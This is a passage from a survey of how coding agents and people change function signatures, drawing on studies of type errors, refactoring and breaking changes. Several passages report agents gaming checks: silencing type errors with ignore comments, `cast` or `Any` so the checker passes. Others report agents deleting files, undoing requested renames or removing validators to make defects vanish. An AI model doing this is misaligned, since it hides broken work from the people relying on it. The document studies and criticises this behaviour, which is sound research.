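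Records from code review could fill part of the gap. OpenStack, a large cloud computing project written in Python, uses a review system called Gerrit, which stores every revision of a proposed change up to the one reviewers accept. Cotroneo, De Simone and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing the Context of Bug-Fixing Changes in the OpenStack Cloud Computing Platform*, collected thousands of bug fixes from Gerrit. They found that some fixes also change a method's signature and the calls to it, so programmers can discover that a signature needs changing long after the first draft. But they used only the last revision of each change. The earlier revisions would show which signatures people changed in response to reviewers, though not what happened before the first submission.

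### Why published interfaces stay the same

A signature can also stay the same because changing it has become too difficult. Once other people's programs call `find_user`, its maintainers can't update every call themselves. Library developers usually add a second function instead and deprecate the first, which means announcing that people should stop using it.

He and Xiao (2026), in *Evolution of Deprecated APIs and Their Replacements in Python Libraries*, examined 830 such replacements in 33 libraries, including pandas, Django and NumPy. Of the 210 pairs of functions whose parameters they could match, 59.0% had the same parameters in the old and new versions, and 41.0% had at least one difference. The true share with differences may be higher, because the researchers left out 29 pairs whose parameters had changed too much to match. Counting all 29 as different would raise the share to 48%.

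In more than half of the cases, callers had to use a new name or location but could pass the same arguments. Among methods, 75.8% of replacements were in the same class under a different name. The comparison doesn't cover return types or behaviour, so a replacement may still handle a failed search differently. When only one kind of parameter change occurred, it was most often an added positional parameter (46.0%), about twice as common as a removed one (22.3%). Kim and colleagues found a similar ratio in C projects twenty years earlier.

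The maintainers of `find_user` might add a new function, `get_user`, that returns `User | None`, and mark `find_user` as deprecated. The history of `find_user` would then show a return type that never changed, even though the maintainers had concluded it was wrong.

In 68.6% of the cases that He and Xiao tested, the original call still ran in the release that announced the deprecation. By August 2025, the old call had stopped working or the old definition had been removed in 753 of the 830 cases. Some libraries keep old calls working even after they delete the function. SciPy, a scientific computing library, did this for one function in version 1.8.0, using a Python feature that intercepts requests for names that no longer exist. Keeping old calls working this way requires extra code, which someone has to maintain because an earlier interface turned out to be unsuitable.

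None of this applies to a private helper with two callers in the same file. Its author can change the return type in a minute and has little reason to keep a bad one. Magalhães and colleagues count hints on both public and private functions, so their 86.6% combines types that developers could have changed at any time with types that were hard to change because other people's code already depended on them.

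## How coding agents declare and revise interfaces in real projects

A coding agent can change a signature until it submits its work, and often afterward, since a reviewer can ask for changes. If it writes a `find_user` function that returns `None` despite being declared `-> User`, the agent may respond to mypy's error by fixing the interface or by hiding the error.

### Repairing the interface or silencing the error

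Say the agent is working on the sign-up form, which has to check whether a number is free. A full repair would go like this:

1. The agent runs mypy and reads that `None` does not fit the declared type `User`. It searches the project for calls to `find_user` to see what a failed search means there.
2. The sign-up form needs `None`, so the agent changes the return type to `User | None`. It also rewrites the sentence about `KeyError`, although no tool has objected to it.
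3. It runs mypy again. The first error is gone, but there is a new one in the mailing code, a file the agent has not touched, where `find_user(users, sender_id).email` reads an address from a value that might be `None`.
4. It adds a test for `None` to that line and runs mypy and the project's tests once more.

The agent can also get rid of the first error with a single edit, in any of these ways:

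```python
return None  # type: ignore      (mypy skips this line)
return cast(User, None)          # mypy treats the value as a User
def find_user(...) -> Any:       # mypy stops checking the result
```

Mypy then reports no errors, just as it does after the full repair, but the mailing code still breaks when a sender doesn't exist. Tests of `find_user` give the same result in both cases because the function still returns `None`. Only a test of the mailing code with an unknown sender would fail.

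Silencing the error takes one edit, on or near the line given in the message, while repairing it requires edits to the signature, the docstring and at least one other file, and produces a new error on the way. Either approach satisfies an instruction to "make the type checker pass". An agent is more likely to make the repair if the task mentions the form, if a test covers the callers, or if a reviewer or a project rule forbids `Any` and ignore comments.

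How the agent learns about the error depends on the software around it. Some agents see it only if they choose to run the checker. Others receive errors automatically after each edit from a language server, a program that supplies code editors with error messages and the locations of definitions and uses. *openJiuwen* (2026) describes a design that ranks these messages, removes duplicates and limits how many the agent sees per file and in total. The limit saves space, but if a new return type breaks forty callers, the agent may see only some of the errors at first.

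An agent that has to run the checker itself may not do so. *Trellis* (Du, Ou and colleagues, 2026) studied three open-weight models with 30 to 120 billion parameters on C, C++ and TypeScript tasks. Depending on the model, 24% to 37% of the attempts that produced a final patch introduced a compiler error along the way. Of those attempts, 30% to 74% still had a compiler error at the end. In 17% to 38% of them, the agent never compiled the affected file after introducing an error. The strongest commercial models probably do better.

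When the agents did repair an error, more than half of the repairs changed only one to five lines. In 40% to 60% of cases, changes inside the original edit were enough to make the file compile. Du and colleagues compared only the broken and repaired versions of a single file, so these figures leave out any work on callers in other files. The small repairs therefore don't rule out proper signature changes, which often require edits elsewhere.

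Trellis compiles an edit while the model is still writing it. When the compiler finds an error, it also identifies the last point from which different code could still avoid that error. Trellis estimates how much work restarting from various points would take and how likely each restart is to succeed, then picks the point with the least expected work. If the model writes `return None` in a function declared `-> User`, that point would usually be just before the `return`, which keeps the signature. Repeated failures from that point lower its estimated chance of success, so Trellis may go further back or return control to the agent. Trellis also tolerates some errors that an unfinished change may cause, which an agent needs in order to change a return type before updating the callers.

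### Finding every caller

Step 1 of the repair assumes that the agent can find the calls. Xu (2026), in *Does a Language Server Save Tokens for Coding Agents?*, asked Claude Opus 4.8 to list every call to each of five functions in requests, a Python library for web connections. Using text search, the agent found 67% of the calls, and about a quarter of the entries it listed were not calls. With a language server, every entry was a real call, but the agent still found only 66% of the calls. Xu attributes the missed calls to how thoroughly the agent searches rather than to which tool it uses.

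At that rate, an agent would overlook about 13 of 40 callers of `find_user`. After a change of return type, a type checker catches many of the callers that no longer fit, provided they have type declarations. It doesn't help with a changed docstring. If the function used to return `None` and now raises a `KeyError`, every call still passes the check.

In a small study that Xu calls preliminary, agents with text search completed every multi-file rename in TypeScript projects, while agents whose language server returned only locations failed three quarters of them by missing a call. An improved server closed most of the gap, but a rename also has to update comments, docstrings and other strings that mention the old name, which a language server doesn't count as uses.

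In *Fixed or Deleted?* (Wynter, 2026), three Claude models repaired defects planted in pull requests to open-source projects. In one pull request, a shared function had a new required parameter that four existing calls didn't supply. In every run, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 gave the parameter a default value, which made all four calls valid with one change to the signature. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, working alone, either did the same or corrected all four calls.

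The study counts all these runs as repairs, but adding a default fixes the old calls only if the function can work with that value. If `find_user` gains a required database connection and an agent makes it default to `None`, the old calls pass the check but have no database to search. Whoever made the parameter required may also have wanted callers to choose the value. The agents had no compiler and couldn't run tests, so they could judge whether a default was suitable only by reading the code.

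In other runs, the agents received findings from CodeAssure, a commercial checker that Wynter's company develops. The checker reported only one of the four broken calls. In four of five runs, Haiku corrected that call and stopped, leaving the other three broken. The larger models still added the default. A limit on error messages, like the one in openJiuwen, could mislead a weaker agent in the same way unless the agent reruns the check.

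Some agents eliminated a problem by removing the code that had it. Without the checker's findings, Fable deleted or emptied a newly added file, or undid a rename that was the point of the change, in 44 of 125 runs. Sonnet did so in 31 runs and Haiku in 13. Most of these defects broke a project's own rules and were not type errors, so the rates don't apply to `find_user`. But in two Python pull requests, some agents kept the file and deleted a validator from a class because the validator needed a forbidden import. The class kept its name but no longer checked its input, a change that a type checker would not report.

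### What session records could show

No published study seems to count how often agents change a signature after writing it, or at what point in their work, though this would be the most direct evidence on interface revision. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) comes fairly close. It converts agent sessions into sequences using 13 symbols, including one for editing a file again and one for a failed test, but it doesn't distinguish signature changes from other edits, so a new return type and a new loop get the same symbol.

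*AgentLogs* (2026) collects 635,886 sessions, including failed ones, from GitHub's cloud agent platform, covering 40,565 public repositories. The logs include each file edit and tool call, so researchers could replay the edits to study how agents revise interfaces. They could compare each function's signature before and after an edit, and check whether the change followed a type error, a failed test or a user request. They could also count how often agents responded to a type error by using `any`.

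Studies of interfaces in agents' real projects use commits and pull requests, so they miss whatever agents and users dropped before committing. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this may be a lot. In almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers, only 59% of the code that agents produced survived into the users' commits. This figure is not directly comparable to the 37% of human changes that Negara and colleagues found lost before a commit, because it measures surviving code, while theirs counts overwritten editing operations.

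### How often agents add `any`

Three of those studies draw on the same collection, *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), which contains 932,791 pull requests by five agents (OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code) from 116,211 GitHub repositories. A subset of 33,596 pull requests, from repositories with more than 100 stars, also includes the code changes and reviewers' comments. The collection ends on August 1, 2025.

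A model that has to declare a type before writing the body might, in theory, choose a vague one that the body is unlikely to contradict. *Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (Lee, Ul Hassan and Hindle, 2026) compared how often agents and people add `any`, the vaguest type in TypeScript. The study used pattern searches and then GPT-4o to select TypeScript pull requests that dealt with types, 545 by agents and 269 by people. The agents' pull requests added `any` 2.16 times on average, nine times the human average of 0.24.

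The difference is smaller than the ratio suggests. Lee and colleagues report a Cohen's d of 0.32, which is usually considered a small effect. Cohen's d is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the counts vary. Here it implies a standard deviation of about six, far above either average, so most pull requests probably added few or no uses of `any`, and a minority added a great many. The count also includes `any` on local variables inside function bodies, so it doesn't measure how often signatures are vague.

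The comparison also doesn't account for the size of a pull request. The agents' pull requests contained between 5.5 and 6.7 different advanced type features on average, depending on the agent, compared with 2.66 for people. This may be because the agents changed more type-related code altogether, which would raise the number of `any`s even if they were no more careless per line. The tasks may also have differed, and converting an untyped file to TypeScript tends to add far more `any`s than fixing one function. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), another comparison of agent and human pull requests, found that restructuring existing code made up 24.9% of the agents' work and 14.9% of the people's.

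Agents also removed `any`. Cursor added 2.46 uses of `any` for each one it removed and Codex added 2.34, while Copilot removed more than it added. Instructions, tasks and the software around the model probably influence how often agents write vague types, in addition to any effect of left-to-right generation, because the agents differed even though all of them ran on models that write that way.

Reviewers accepted 45.8% of the agents' pull requests and 25.3% of the human ones, which Lee and colleagues describe as surprising. They rejected 42.6% of the agents' and 2.6% of the human ones. The remaining pull requests, about 12% of the agents' and 72% of the human ones, were still undecided when the researchers collected the data. Among those with a decision, reviewers accepted about 52% of the agents' and 91% of the human ones. The study doesn't compare acceptance with and without `any`, so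 these rates don't show what reviewers thought of it.

### Renames, parameters and types in Java

Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Refactoring*, studied refactoring, or restructuring code without changing what it does. A detection tool found 51,412 refactorings in 14,998 commits by agents across 1,613 Java projects. The 26.1% of commits whose messages showed that refactoring was intended contained 32,611 of them. The table compares the makeup of these refactorings with human figures from an earlier study. Where the published ranking omits the agents' share, the table gives the highest value that share could have.

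| Refactoring | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Rename a variable | 7.6% | 3.3% |
| Rename a parameter | 4.9% | 3.0% |
| Rename a method | 4.3% | 4.4% |
| Change a variable's type | 6.8% | 7.7% |
| Change a parameter's type | 3.6% | 6.2% |
| Change a return type | at most 3.0% | 4.7% |
| Add a parameter | at most 4.3% | 4.3% |

The agents had larger shares only for changes that don't affect callers, and smaller shares for changes to parameter types and return types, which do. A local variable is invisible outside its function, and Java callers pass arguments by position, so a parameter's name doesn't affect them. In Python it can, because a caller may write `find_user(users, user_id=7)`.

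This is weak support for the idea that agents tidy the inside of functions and leave interfaces alone. The figures are shares of a total, so a few more renamed variables lower every other share. The human figures come from different projects, and Codex wrote 94% of the agents' pull requests, so the agent figures mostly describe one product in mid-2025. The two groups also look similar at the broadest level, where changes confined to signatures, including moves and renames of whole classes, made up 52.4% of the agents' refactorings and 54.9% of the people's.

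As in C, the repair that `find_user` needs might not change its return type, because a Java method declared to return a `User` may return `null`. The detection tool also compares whole commits, so it misses any return type that an agent tried and dropped before committing.

### Breaking changes in Python

*Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) offers a closer comparison because it applies the same detector to changes by agents and people in AIDev's Python projects. The detector reconstructs the code before and after each change and checks for 17 patterns that can make existing callers fail, such as renaming or removing a public function or altering its parameters or return type. It flagged 3.45% of 23,333 patches by agents and 7.40% of 36,991 patches by people, where a patch is the changes that one commit makes to one file.

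The order reverses for maintenance work:

| Task | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| New feature | 2.89% | 7.74% |
| Bug fix | 2.69% | 5.32% |
| Performance | 4.12% | 0.90% |
| Refactoring | 6.72% | 4.36% |
| Chores, such as routine upkeep | 9.35% | 4.95% |

Ferdous and colleagues conclude that agents are safer when writing new code than when maintaining old code. This is plausible because an agent can often add a feature without changing the signatures of existing functions. Refactoring, however, means editing functions that other code already calls, and agents tend to overlook callers. The published rates don't include the number of patches per task, so it is hard to tell how much the results for the smaller categories are due to chance.

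A flagged change isn't necessarily a mistake. Changing `-> User` to `-> User | None` counts as a potential break, and so does renaming a function together with all its callers. The detector reads only the changed code and doesn't check whether anything calls the function. If a user asks an agent to rename twenty functions, the detector will flag twenty potential breaks, even though the user asked for those changes.

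The way people split their work into commits can also inflate their rate. Because the detector examines every commit, it would flag a function that someone adds in one commit and renames in the next, even though no outside code ever used the first name. The human pull requests contained about 36 patches each and the agents' about five, so people had many more chances to make such changes. Some of the 7.40% may therefore be ordinary revision of new interfaces before anyone relied on them.

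### Agents extending their own code

The agents described so far mostly worked on projects that people had designed. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when an agent has to build on interfaces it designed itself. Its 36 programming problems grow over a total of 196 stages. In one problem, the agent first builds a tool that searches Python files, then has to support other languages, then more complicated search patterns. The tests use only the program's external interface, such as its command line, so the agent may choose every internal signature and change it at any later stage. Each stage starts a new conversation, in which the agent sees its earlier code but not the reasoning behind it.

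The agents tended to add new behaviour to existing functions. In one problem, the `main()` function that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages, with nearly identical branches for seven command-line options and no helper function for their shared logic. Orlanski and colleagues gave each function a weight that rises with its length and the number of separate routes through it, then measured the share of a program's total weight in functions with more than ten routes. That share rose in 77% of the agents' runs, compared with 53% of 473 human-run Python projects over their histories.

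The study applies the same formula to agents' programs and established projects, but their histories differ. An agent's program starts from nothing and gains a whole feature at each stage, while most commits in an established project change much less. The finding that agents' code deteriorates five times as fast per step is therefore not very informative. Comparing the direction of change is fairer, although a new program still has more room to become complicated.

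Requiring a plan before any code helped at the start, but across the models such prompts didn't slow the later decline. When GPT-5.5 had to plan first, the share of weight in complicated functions averaged 0.29 instead of 0.49, but the model passed every test at only 8.2% of the stages, down from 14.8%. Orlanski and colleagues didn't count changes to signatures, so the agents may have revised some of them. But the overgrown functions suggest that the agents often extended a function's body where a person might have written a new interface.

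### Types declared after the code

An agent can also declare types after the body exists. In *AgenticTyper* (Pohle, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents added types to two company projects in JavaScript, which has no type declarations of its own. The agents wrote the types in comments that the TypeScript compiler can check. After each edit, the system compared the resulting JavaScript with the original and warned the agent if the executable code had changed. The agents had to find types that described a fixed body, the reverse of HumanEval, where the model has to write a body for a fixed header.

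The compiler initially reported 633 type errors in 81,000 lines. The agents dealt with all of them in 20 minutes for $25, a job that had taken an experienced developer a full working day. But they often silenced errors instead of fixing them, leaving an average of 409 comments that tell the compiler to expect an error on the next line. Pohle considers 383 of these necessary, because removing those errors would have changed what the program does. The agents also marked suspected bugs for a person to look at, which is more honest than declaring `any` because the next reader can see that something is unresolved.

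The other 26 comments were avoidable. In some of those cases, an agent silenced the same problem in several places where the code used a value, when it could have dealt with it once at the source. So even when agents could see the finished body, they sometimes silenced the problems caused by a bad declaration instead of correcting it.

A JavaScript version of `find_user` would be a good candidate for this method, because the agent could read `return null` before declaring the result. In the first stage, however, the compiler would still accept a declaration that the function always returns a `User`. Pohle's plan leaves strict checks, including those for `null`, to a third stage that did not yet exist at the time of the paper.

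### Newer agents

The figures for `any`, Java refactoring and Python breaking changes describe agents from before August 2025, and agents have improved greatly since. On *TensorBench* (2026), where agents extend a framework for numerical computing, 27.1% of the patches by Claude 4.6 broke at least one existing test, compared with 16.1% for its successor, Claude 4.7. The rate for OpenAI's models rose from 28.1% for Codex 5.3 to 36.7% for Codex 5.4, then fell to 23.6% for Codex 5.5, although each model solved more tasks than the one before. A test can break for many reasons besides a changed interface, so these rates are not a direct update to the AIDev figures.
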